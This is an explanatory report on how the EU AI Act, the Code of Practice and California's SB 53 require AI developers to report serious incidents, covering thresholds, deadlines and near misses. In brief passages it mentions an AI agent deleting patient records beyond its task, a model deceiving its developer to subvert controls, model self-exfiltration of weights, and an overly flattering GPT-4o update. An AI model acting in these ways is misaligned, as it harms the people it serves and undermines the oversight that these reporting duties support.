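# Mandatory serious-incident reporting duties for AI developers and their thresholds

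## What an incident-reporting duty consists of

An incident-reporting duty legally requires a company to tell a public authority when one of its products or operations has caused serious harm or, under some laws, nearly caused it. Airlines, drug makers, nuclear plants and hospitals have had such duties for decades, but they are new for AI developers. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, California's SB 53 of 2025 and New York's RAISE Act, amended in 2026, each contain one.

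*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote for the state's governor, lists four things any reporting system must settle: which events count, what a report must contain, who reports and who receives the report. A statute must also settle which AI systems it covers, how closely the AI must be linked to the harm, when the reporting deadline starts to run, what becomes public and what the penalty is for failing to report. Several of these choices can each determine whether a company must report an incident.

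### One deletion under different rules

A software company sells hospitals an AI agent, a program in which a language model plans and carries out tasks through other software with little supervision. The company pays for access to the model, which a large developer trained. A hospital uses the agent to merge duplicate patient files, and the agent deletes 30,000 records.

SB 53 puts its reporting duty on frontier developers, companies that train a model using more than a set amount of computation. The software company has not trained such a model, so it does not have to report to California. The model's developer might have to report the deletion, but it may never hear about it. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, an account of a closed meeting of 36 experts in December 2025, explains that developers know how the model behaves and the organisations that use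 it see what happens in the world, but confidentiality clauses typically stop each from seeing the other's data. Article 73 of the AI Act places the duty on the provider, the company that develops a system and markets it, which here is the software company.

Which systems a duty covers matters just as much. Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems, which the Act identifies mainly by their use, for example in hiring or credit. A tool for tidying files might fall outside the list, in which case no Article 73 report is due even if it deletes many records. California's duty instead applies to frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026). If the agent ran on a smaller model, California's duty would not apply, even if the hospital lost the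 same files.

The event that triggers the duty under Article 73 is a *serious incident*, an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four listed kinds of harm. One of the four is a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists the loss of patient data that nobody can reliably restore among the signs of irreversibility. So if the hospital counts as critical infrastructure, whether a report is due under this heading depends more on its backups than on what the agent did. A report is probably due within two days unless the hospital has a good copy of the data from the previous evening.

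Suppose instead that the backup works but takes a day to load, and in the meantime a patient whose allergy warning is missing gets the wrong drug and stays in hospital a week longer. The event is now reportable, because the draft lists a prolonged hospital stay as an example of serious harm to health. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the wording of SB 53, under which the deletion might count as loss of control of a frontier model, but only if it caused death or bodily injury.

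The damage could also be spread thinly, with the same fault removing 500 records at each of 60 hospitals. Whether this counts as one incident or sixty can decide whether anybody crosses the threshold, and Sidhu and colleagues list the question as an open problem. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found no working rule in the AI Act or SB 53 for adding up small related events. The EU's rules on digital failures in finance do require financial firms to pool incidents that share a root cause.

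The Commission's draft uses a but-for test for causation. The malfunction is a cause if the harm would not have happened, or probably would not have happened, without it. This holds even if the harm comes through a person's action, as when a doctor prescribes the wrong drug because the record is gone. But the draft leaves out harm that stems from wrong or unexpected use by the system's users. If a hospital technician had given the agent an administrator's password against the instructions, the software company would blame the technician. It might well lose that argument, because the draft keeps reasonably foreseeable misuse in scope, and giving an agent too much access is highly foreseeable.

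The *reporting clock*, the time allowed for a report, needs a starting point. Suppose the agent deletes the files on 1 June, the hospital tells the software company on 12 June, and the company's engineers trace the loss to the agent on 25 June. Article 73 ordinarily gives a provider at most 15 days from when it becomes aware of the serious incident. If the company became aware on 12 June, the report is due by 27 June. Counting from the deletion would make it due on 16 June, four days after the company first heard of the loss, and counting from the confirmed cause would make it due on 10 July. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report so that companies don't wait for certainty. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) suggests the same approach for severe AI incidents, with a quick notice first and the findings later.

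The remaining parts of the duty mainly affect whether the company sends the report and what others can do with it. In the EU, reports go to a national market surveillance authority, which can order corrective measures. In California, they go to the Office of Emergency Services. Wei and Heim studied nine American industries and found that regulators usually run the mandatory schemes, while agencies without powers to punish tend to run the ones meant for learning. The standard example of a learning scheme is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator. NASA removes the reporters' identities, and the regulator cannot use the reports for enforcement, with some exceptions. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. The model does not transfer easily to other industries, though. The railway regulator set up a similar scheme, also run by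 NASA, and only 23 of 800 railway companies took part.

California's incident report has four parts: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model, according to the statutory text at Counsel Stack. The public will not see these reports because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law, according to the bill text from the law firm Sidley. The public will get an anonymised annual report, starting by January 2027, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' summary, *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, which also puts the civil penalties at up to $1 million per violation.

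A penalty works only where the duty is clear. Wei and Heim cite research on American data-breach laws, some of which exempted encrypted data. Under those exemptions, companies kept quiet even when thieves had also taken the decryption key, and consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. In the hospital case, the unclear word is "irreversible". The software company could argue that the deletion was reversible because pharmacy and laboratory systems still hold much of what the agent deleted, so staff can eventually rebuild the records.

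### Harm thresholds, risk thresholds and near misses

The *reporting threshold* is the test an event must meet before the law requires a report. Most of the variations above depended on a harm threshold, which is met only if someone or something has already been harmed. A risk threshold is met if the event made serious harm likely, or more likely than the law allows. Suppose an administrator notices the agent deleting files, cuts off its access after 200 deletions and restores the files before the morning round. This is a *near miss*, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. It might have to be reported under a risk threshold, but not under a harm threshold.

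AI laws so far mostly require developers to report an incident only if it has caused harm. Gomez and colleagues read all four of the EU's incident categories this way, with a partial exception for fundamental rights. They found only one trigger in SB 53 that doesn't require confirmed harm, which applies when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls.

Some other fields require reports before harm occurs or spreads. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) cites American air-safety rules, which make some malfunctions reportable even when nobody is harmed. Under the World Health Organization's regulations, a country must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues would apply the same approach to AI when three conditions hold together: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is probable if nobody does,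 and no single party can see both the danger and the damage. The last condition seems the strongest argument in the AI case. A developer that discovers the theft of its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot see what the thief does next, so a duty to report that depends on injury would depend on facts the developer may never learn.

The main objections to risk thresholds are that they can produce too many reports and that they rely on judgement. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that overly broad criteria in other fields have sometimes made important reports hard to find among the rest. It recommends starting with a tightly defined set of harms and widening the criteria after regular review of the reports received. However, such reviews cannot reveal near misses that the narrow criteria excluded. The report would partly address this through voluntary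 reports from users. The Future Society's account also favours mandatory reports for severe events and voluntary channels for near misses. Sidhu and colleagues note that researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, would go further and require near misses to be reported by law.

Severe harm is rare, so recording near misses as well provides more cases to learn from. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm, and another estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events. Nobody knows whether AI failures follow the same proportions. Near misses may also reveal things a harm threshold overlooks. Gomez and colleagues applied their criteria for international escalation to ten documented AI incidents. One was an exposed database on a platform for AI agents. It scored only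 2 to 3 on a five-point scale for actual harm, but 4 to 5 for the harm possible had someone exploited it, and it qualified because of the near-miss criterion. The same criteria excluded an alleged plot to use ricin, which was also a near miss, so a near-miss clause does not guarantee that every near miss is caught.

Sidhu and colleagues say that there is no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, and found no legal duty to report them.

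### Early warning and a record for learning

Lawmakers want these reports to give early warning and to build a record from which authorities and companies can learn. The Commission's draft lists early warning first among its aims, followed by accountability, quick corrective action and public trust. One report can be enough for a warning. If the authority hears that an AI agent at one hospital deletes patient files, it can tell other hospitals to switch the agent off that afternoon, without knowing how many similar cases went unreported.

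Learning from incidents requires more information, because it depends on comparison. If an authority holds twelve reports about an agent used in 800 hospitals and three about a competitor used in 20, the competitor has ten times as many reports per hospital. To make such comparisons, the authority needs to know each system's *exposure*, the amount of operation during which incidents could have occurred, which one might count in agent runs or, for cars, in miles driven. None of the four items on California's form would supply this information.

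Even when exposure is known, the comparison may mislead, for example if the first agent's customers check their logs every night and the second's do not. *Capture probability* is the chance that somebody notices an event of interest, that it meets the threshold, and that a report follows. When this probability is low or unknown, a short list of reports may reflect either safe products or inattentive owners. Automated monitors do not report every AI incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

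Measuring capture probability requires a second count from outside the reporting system. For HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, for example, the inspector general of the US health department checked whether hospitals' systems had recorded harm events that its own earlier review had identified. Half were missing, often because staff used a narrow definition of harm. The companion memo, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, covers the 94 events that hospitals did record. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of these externally, and they reported 5. If the 94 were about half of all harm events in the sample, hospitals filed 5 mandatory reports for about 190 events.

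The share of harm events that hospitals capture also changes over time. According to TechTarget, an earlier inspection in 2012 found that hospitals had missed 86% of harm events, compared with 49% in the later one. If the true amount of harm had stayed the same, the hospitals' own counts would have more than tripled even though patient safety had not changed.

Reporting systems can capture most incidents. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States reach the aviation regulator's database, which is supplemented by at least ten other systems. However, a bird strike is easier to recognise than a language model's mistake in a patient file.

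The two purposes, learning and accountability, can also conflict. Learning requires companies to be candid about causes, and Wei and Heim observe that companies hold back when the recipient can fine them. They found few systems that achieve both purposes and suggest that separate systems may be necessary. Because first reports contain little detail, CSET proposes an independent agency that would investigate afterwards and find what the company did not yet know or did not report.

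### What companies disclosed before the duties began

Before 2026, the large Western developers decided for themselves what to disclose about their failures. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, reviewed the public documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI and found no framework for reporting serious incidents. OpenAI told the institute that it had internal response plans for AI safety incidents, and that it had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o that turned out to be overly flattering.

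Most of what the companies published concerned other people's misconduct. The institute lists eight OpenAI reports between February 2024 and October 2025 on malicious uses of its models, such as covert influence operations, and two from Anthropic in 2025. Google published one study of how attackers tried to misuse its Gemini models. Meta's quarterly reports covered its social platforms, not its AI models. A hospital's deleted records would not naturally have fit in any of these publications. They describe cases that the companies detected and chose to write up, so they give little idea of how many others there were.

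Promises to notify governments were narrow. Anthropic promised to tell the US government if a model needed stronger protections than its second safety level, and Google DeepMind said it would "aim to share" information about a model that posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Both commitments concerned a model's possible capabilities rather than its actions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had also signed an agreement through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The institute could not establish how the agreement worked in practice.

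The Chinese companies in the indicator, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, already had a legal duty under rules from 2023, which require providers of generative AI to remove unlawful content and report it to the authorities. This duty covers what a model writes and would not apply to an agent that deletes a hospital's files.

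## Article 73 of the EU AI Act: incidents with high-risk systems

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. A system can be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, policing or emergency triage. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on lifts, toys and medical devices.

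Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Those rules now start in December 2027 for Annex III and August 2028 for Annex I, so it is doubtful whether any company has to file a report today.

The Commission's guidance is also unfinished, so its readings of the article are provisional. The Act set a deadline of 2 August 2025 for the guidance, and the Commission published a draft on 26 September 2025. In a client alert, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), the law firm Latham & Watkins noted many placeholders in the draft and expected a final version to apply from August 2026. No final version seems to have appeared. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists the guidance as a draft on a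 page that already gives the postponed dates.

### The four harms

A serious incident occurs when something goes wrong with the system and leads to one of four harms. The Act does not define "incident". The European Commission reads "malfunction" as a failure to perform as intended or to reach the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation. Its examples of incidents and malfunctions include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. Almost any fault would fit these terms, so in practice the type and severity of the harm determine whether a report is due.

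**Death or serious harm to health.** Harm to one person is enough to meet this threshold. The Commission's examples of serious harm, taken largely from guidance on medical devices, include temporary impairment of a body function, unplanned treatment to prevent such an impairment, and a psychological illness that keeps someone from significant life activities.

**Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.** The Commission's draft sets a fairly low bar for "serious", since a disruption of social and economic activities can qualify. The requirement that the disruption also be "irreversible" excludes far more incidents. The draft's examples of irreversible disruption include contaminated soil or water, and a substation or rail junction that would take years to repair or replace. If a faulty AI system blacked out a city for three days but left the equipment intact, the blackout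 would not count under this heading. The provider might still have to report it under another, for instance if a patient on a home ventilator died. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, has a much wider test, which covers incidents that have caused or could cause severe operational disruption of a service, whether or not the damage lasts.

**Infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights.** This heading lacks the word "serious", which appears in the other three. Taken literally, it could cover unlawful discrimination against a single job applicant. The European Commission reads it more narrowly and would require a report only if the infringement significantly interferes with rights on a large scale. It argues that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that require no action. Its examples are a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity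 or gender, a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods, and a biometric system that often misidentifies people of particular ethnic backgrounds.

The OECD's definition of a serious AI incident requires a "serious" violation of human rights, and the Commission wants to stay close to the OECD's framework. But a court might conclude that EU lawmakers left the word out on purpose. The large-scale test is also weak in practice, because discrimination by a hiring system usually shows up only in statistics on many applicants, and each employer sees only its own. The provider may be the only party able to combine the figures, and it has little reason to do so.

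**Serious harm to property or the environment.** In its draft, the Commission judges property damage mainly by whether the owner can still use the item for its intended purpose. The damage should also exceed 5% of the purchase price, so damage of €10,000 or less to a machine that cost €200,000 would not count. The Commission also considers cultural value and people's livelihoods. For environmental harm, it uses tests from EU environmental law, such as how long the damage lasts and whether it is reversible.

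Besides these four harms, Article 73 mentions a "widespread infringement", which the Act defines as a breach of EU law protecting individuals that "has harmed or is likely to harm" collective interests across several member states. The Commission considers such an infringement reportable only if it is also a serious incident, so the term would just shorten the deadline for events that providers must report anyway. The Commission thus rejects the plain reading of "likely to harm", under which likely harm would be enough to trigger reporting.

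### From discovery to report

*Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to report a serious incident immediately after establishing a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one.

In one of the European Commission's examples of an indirect link, a system misreads a medical image, which leads a physician to a wrong diagnosis. In another, a recruitment system discards qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity before the employer sees their applications. Latham & Watkins take such examples as a sign that the Commission wants a broad reporting duty. In a third example, which fits less well with the rest of the draft, a credit-scoring system wrongly marks one person as unreliable and the lender refuses a loan. The system indirectly caused the refusal, but one refused loan would not meet the Commission's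 large-scale test for rights infringements, so the provider would probably not have to report it.

Providers must report immediately, and the fixed periods below are only outer limits. A provider that confirms the link on the third day cannot wait until the fifteenth to report.

| Event | Latest date for the report, counted from awareness |
|---|---|
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |
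| Death | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days |

The Act is less clear about what the provider must be aware of. The general reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware of "the serious incident", and by definition an event is a serious incident only if the AI system led to the harm. A provider that knows a patient was injured, but has no reason to suspect its software, may not yet be aware of one. The European Commission's reporting template, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), supports this reading. It has separate fields for the date of the incident, the date of detection and the "manufacturer awareness date of reportability". This reading could reward slow internal reviews, because a company that takes a month to connect an injury with its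 product can give a later awareness date. Providers have less room for delay after a death, because they must report as soon as they suspect a causal relationship.

The template also has fields for which authority is to receive the report and whether the report is initial, a follow-up or final. The European Commission says that if nobody can tell within two days whether the disruption from an infrastructure failure is irreversible, the provider should submit an incomplete initial report.

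After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft's list of possible alterations includes software updates, configuration changes, overwritten training data and modified log files. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures, which can include a recall or a ban on sales. It must also notify the Commission of every serious incident, even if it has taken no action itself.

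Under Article 26, deployers (the organisations that use the systems) must inform the provider immediately when they identify a serious incident, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's obligations. This probably explains why Article 73 counts its deadlines from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If the phrase covered every deployer, a provider could miss its deadline before hearing of the incident.

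The Digital Omnibus changed who receives some reports. If one company or corporate group develops both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it, the provider now reports to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. A model developer that sells a hiring tool built on its own model would report to the AI Office, but a software firm that sells a similar tool built on another company's model would still report to a national authority. Exceptions to this rule include AI in Annex I products and in critical infrastructure. The AI Office also receives reports about high-risk systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines.

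Latham & Watkins put the maximum fine for failing to report at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### A triage tool that ranks a patient too low

A hospital's emergency department uses an AI tool that ranks waiting patients by urgency. On 1 March the tool gives a low rank to a woman with early sepsis. The doctor follows the ranking and reaches her after five hours. She spends nine days in intensive care and recovers. Emergency triage is one of the uses listed in Annex III. This example assumes that the tool is not a medical device and that Article 73 applies in full.

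The provider probably could not deny a malfunction on the ground that the tool performed as documented, because the Commission lists misclassifications as incidents or malfunctions without requiring the error rate to exceed the documented one. Suppose the documentation states that the tool recognises 95% of urgent cases, and hospitals use it on 10,000 such cases a year. At that rate, the tool would miss about 500, and the provider would have to report each miss that seriously harmed a patient.

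Intensive care clearly meets the test for serious harm to health. Causation depends on what would have happened without the wrong ranking. Treatment for sepsis is urgent, so the provider would struggle to deny a reasonable likelihood that the delay made her worse. If the doctor had instead examined her at once, ignored the ranking and mistaken the sepsis for flu, the harm would have happened without the tool, and no report would be due.

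The doctor's part in the harm does not by itself excuse the provider, because hospitals buy a ranking tool so that doctors will follow its rankings. The provider would have a better argument if a nurse had written a dangerously low blood pressure on the chart and the doctor had overlooked it, because the draft excludes users' unexpected errors. Even then, an authority could answer that tired doctors can be expected to over-rely on a ranking, and the Act's rules on human oversight mention over-reliance on a system's output.

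Suppose the hospital's review links the delay to the tool on 10 March, and the hospital tells the provider on 11 March. The provider must report by 26 March, or by 21 March if the woman had died before the hospital told it. If the provider's engineers reproduce the error on 14 March, it must report immediately.

The provider will probably want to make the tool more cautious that same evening to protect other patients. Because this would alter a component involved in the incident, the provider must tell the authority first. The sensible course is to send an incomplete report and then install the change, which could mean reporting almost two weeks earlier.

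### Products with reporting rules of their own

The outcome changes if the triage tool is a medical device. EU law generally treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to help diagnose or treat individual patients, so many triage tools may qualify. For medical devices and AI safety components of them, Article 73(10) limits the reporting duty to infringements of fundamental-rights obligations. The provider would therefore report the sepsis case under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, not the AI Act. It would have to report under the AI Act if, for example, the tool systematically ranked patients from one ethnic group too low.

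The Commission's example of the misread medical image also illustrates indirect causation with an injury that Article 73 would usually not require anybody to report, because a tool that analyses medical images for diagnosis is almost always a medical device.

Regulators can still learn of such injuries, because the Medical Device Regulation has its own reporting duty. Its definition of a serious incident is also wider, because it covers those that might have led to death or a serious deterioration in health. If the doctor caught the triage tool's mistake in time, the near miss could be reportable under the device rules even though the AI Act would not require a report.

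Paragraph 9 limits the duty to rights infringements for Annex III systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties under EU law. The European Commission counts NIS2 and the directive on critical entities among the equivalent laws. NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. The Commission concludes that only rights infringements are reportable under the AI Act for AI used as a safety component in digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. On this reading, the Act's category of serious incidents involving critical infrastructure has little effect on these systems.

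In one of the Commission's examples, an electricity network uses an AI system to decide which areas lose power when supply runs short. The system uses a stand-in for household income and keeps cutting off poorer areas. The AI Act would still require a report of this discrimination, but if the same system caused a permanent failure of the network, the report would go to another authority under NIS2.

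The Commission's conclusion may go further than the Act allows. Paragraph 9 exempts *providers* that are subject to equivalent duties, whereas the Commission bases the exemption on the sector where the AI is used. NIS2 applies to the electricity network operator, but the small company that sold it the software may have no NIS2 duties. If the final guidance keeps the sector-wide exemption, nobody may report that company's faulty product as an AI failure. The network operator would report the outage, perhaps without knowing that the software caused it.

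Similar rules apply to finance because of DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance. A bank would report a crash of its credit-scoring system under DORA, but it would report under the AI Act if the system's use of postcodes led it to reject applicants from mainly minority neighbourhoods.

Makers of AI for lifts or toys may have to report the same incident twice, under the AI Act and under the law for their product. AI in cars, aircraft and ships falls outside Article 73 because the Act leaves those sectors to their own legislation. The draft guidance puts machinery in the same group as lifts and toys, but the Digital Omnibus has since moved it to the group that includes cars. The Commission must now add requirements reflecting Article 73 to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

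### What applies today

The European Union postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up enforcement authorities. The postponement covers only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it kept the general starting date of 2 August 2026. According to the client briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the remaining provisions began to apply on that date without the full high-risk regime, and the main new duties in practice concern transparency, such as marking AI-generated content.

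Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry, *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, records the incident-reporting duty as in force since 2 August 2026. It also treats the Omnibus as having brought the duty forward for products covered by Section A of Annex I. The Act originally delayed both the classification of those products and the "corresponding obligations" until August 2027. The new wording delays the classification further but no longer mentions the obligations.

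There are good reasons to doubt that the duty binds anyone yet. Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, but Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, has been postponed. Deployers' duty to tell providers about incidents has been postponed too. The requirement to write the technical documentation against which the Commission would judge a malfunction has not taken effect either.

The transitional rule in Article 111 is a stronger reason. For high-risk systems already on the market when Chapter III starts to apply, the whole Regulation applies only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If Chapter III starts to apply on the postponed dates, as the recitals suggest, the rule exempts all high-risk systems now on sale unless they are significantly redesigned later. The exemption would cover the hospital's triage tool, and a provider with an incident today could reasonably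 argue that it has no duty to report it. A cautious provider might still report it, because Article 73 is formally in force and the Omnibus does not expressly suspend the duty.

The exemption could last well beyond 2027. According to the recitals, if a provider lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling units of the same type and model afterwards without additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same. A triage tool first supplied to a hospital in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 73 for years. But providers update AI software often, and the Omnibus does not specify whether retraining a model counts as a significant change in design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

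## The EU duty on the most capable general-purpose models

The AI Act's other reporting duty, Article 55(1)(c), already binds providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general models. The Digital Omnibus did not postpone it. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the article as requiring providers to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The reports go to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities.

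This duty applies to the model, whereas Article 73 applies to a high-risk system built for a particular use. In the case of the hospital's deleted records, Article 73 could apply only to the software company. Article 55 would put a duty on the model's developer if the model is in the systemic-risk category and the deletion is a serious incident. A developer that sells its own high-risk system could have both duties. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover Article 55, so its interpretations of the four harms do not determine what a model developer must report under that article.

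The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would fall under the EU duty but not under California's. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules for these models assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the rules, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years and asked the Commission to update it.

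### The incident commitment in the Code of Practice

The Act leaves the details of reporting to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments that the Commission published in July 2025. Commitment 9, in the part for models with systemic risk, covers serious incidents. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces that part.

Companies that sign the Code agree to look for incidents outside their own systems. They review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and they tell customers and other third parties how to report an incident to the company or the authorities. They also "consider" a list of monitoring methods, which includes watching public forums and software repositories, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026). These steps might help a developer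 learn of the deleted hospital records, but the Code cannot oblige the hospital to tell the developer about the deletion.

The initial report has seven parts:

- the start and end dates of the incident
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the material available on the model's part in the incident
- what the company has done or intends to do
- what it recommends that the authorities do

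The company must later add a root cause analysis and any related patterns found in its monitoring. It reports to the best of its knowledge and records what it does not yet know. None of these items covers how much customers used the model, so the reports alone would not be enough to calculate an incident rate.

The deadline for the initial report depends on what the model's involvement led to, directly or indirectly.

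| Event | Latest date for the initial report, counted from awareness of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The Code allows exceptions only in "exceptional circumstances". A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report, but the deadline is counted from the day the company learns that its model was involved, which may be earlier. Suppose a man dies after taking a dose of medicine that a chatbot recommended, and his family tells the developer about the conversation on 20 March. On 5 April, the developer's doctors conclude that the advice probably contributed to his death. Read literally, the Code required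 a report by 30 March, before the developer had grounds to suspect the link. The sensible reading is that a company has ten days to find out whether a link is likely, and should send an incomplete report if it can't tell.

While an incident remains unresolved, the developer must update its report at least every four weeks. A final report covering all the required information is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. For example, if a developer discovers on 20 May that an intruder has copied its model's weights, the initial report is due by 25 May. If the developer submits it that day, updates are due by 22 June and 20 July. If the developer considers the matter resolved on 1 August, the final report is due by 30 September. But it is hard to say when such a theft is resolved, because the developer can close the security hole but cannot get the copies back.

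Companies may add similar serious incidents to the report on the first one if they occur within the reporting period. This saves paperwork, but counting reports would then undercount incidents. Combined reports also don't cover groups of smaller related events, because each incident included must be serious on its own.

The company must keep its documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. The Code's recitals add that companies need to track relevant information before anything goes wrong, because by the time they notice an incident, the evidence may be overwritten or scattered across several teams. This is especially important for AI agents, whose actions are difficult to reconstruct without logs.

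### Cybersecurity breaches and stolen weights

The five-day deadline covers "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks". Exfiltration means copying the weights out of the developer's systems, and self-exfiltration means the model does this itself. These breaches need not injure anyone, so the category goes well beyond the four harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident.

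It is unclear whether the Code can extend the duty in this way. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions take priority wherever the two conflict, and the Act does not list cybersecurity breaches among its four harms. The closest is serious harm to property. But under the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, such harm depends mainly on whether the owner can still use the item, and a developer can still use its weights after somebody copies them. On a strict reading, the five-day deadline only speeds up reports of breaches that also cause one of the four harms.

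For companies that signed the Code, the broader reading seems to be the better interpretation. The Code lists breaches alongside deaths and damage as events that trigger a report, and under its recitals, it should be interpreted in line with the aim of reducing systemic risk. If a theft of model weights counted only after someone had used them to cause harm, the report would come too late to prevent that harm. A company that did not sign could more easily defend the strict reading, since it never accepted the Code's list.

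The word "cyberattacks" might also cover attacks that customers carry out using a model. If a criminal gang uses a model to break into a company's network, the model is involved in a serious breach even though it did what its user asked. The Code's requirement that developers review police reports supports this reading. Developers that used to choose which cases of malicious use to publish, and when, may now have to report the serious ones to the AI Office within five days of learning that their model was involved. If the gang's attack also contributed to a patient's death, the first report would still be due within five days.

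### The Commission's report template

The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* describes it as a way to demonstrate compliance with Article 55(1)(c), with fields that follow Commitment 9. According to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025), the Commission said the template would promote consistent and transparent reporting.

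The template's questions about causes are more demanding than anything on California's four-part form. The company must state which of the model's outputs led to the incident, what inputs produced them and what other factors contributed. It must also say whether any safeguards failed or somebody got around them. For the deleted hospital records, a full answer would include the instructions the agent received, the commands it issued and the reason no check stopped it.

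The template covers near misses only as part of a report on a serious incident. Suppose an agent destroys a customer's database, and the developer's monitoring shows that a confirmation step had stopped the same command 40 times before. The developer should include those 40 cases if they were plausibly connected to the incident. If the confirmation step had also worked the 41st time, no report would be due, and the AI Office would not learn of any of the attempts this way.

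The AI Office might still learn of near misses through other parts of the Code. Hennis points to three that mention them. Companies must take near misses into account when they identify systemic risks. They must also reassess their safety framework if near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. Such evidence is also a ground for updating the model report, in which a company sets out its risk assessment for the AI Office. This process is slower than an incident report and leaves more to the company's judgement, but it gives companies a reason to record near misses.

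The Commission also states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Hennis argues that this removes an incentive to play down borderline events. It probably removes only part of that incentive, because the company still sends its own analysis of what went wrong to the body that can fine it. act legal compares this to EU data-protection law, under which notifying the authorities of a breach does not automatically lead to sanctions, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice.

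### Signatories, other providers and enforcement

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the incident commitment. Meta refused to sign.

Article 55 binds Meta too if it provides a model with systemic risk in the EU. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may demonstrate compliance through other appropriate methods. A company that has not signed the Code must therefore still report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the Act does not specify a number of days. If such a company took three weeks to report a death, the AI Office would have to argue that the delay was undue, perhaps by pointing to the ten-day limit that other companies had accepted. Even for signatories, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of having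 met the Act's obligations, according to the Code's text on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* page.

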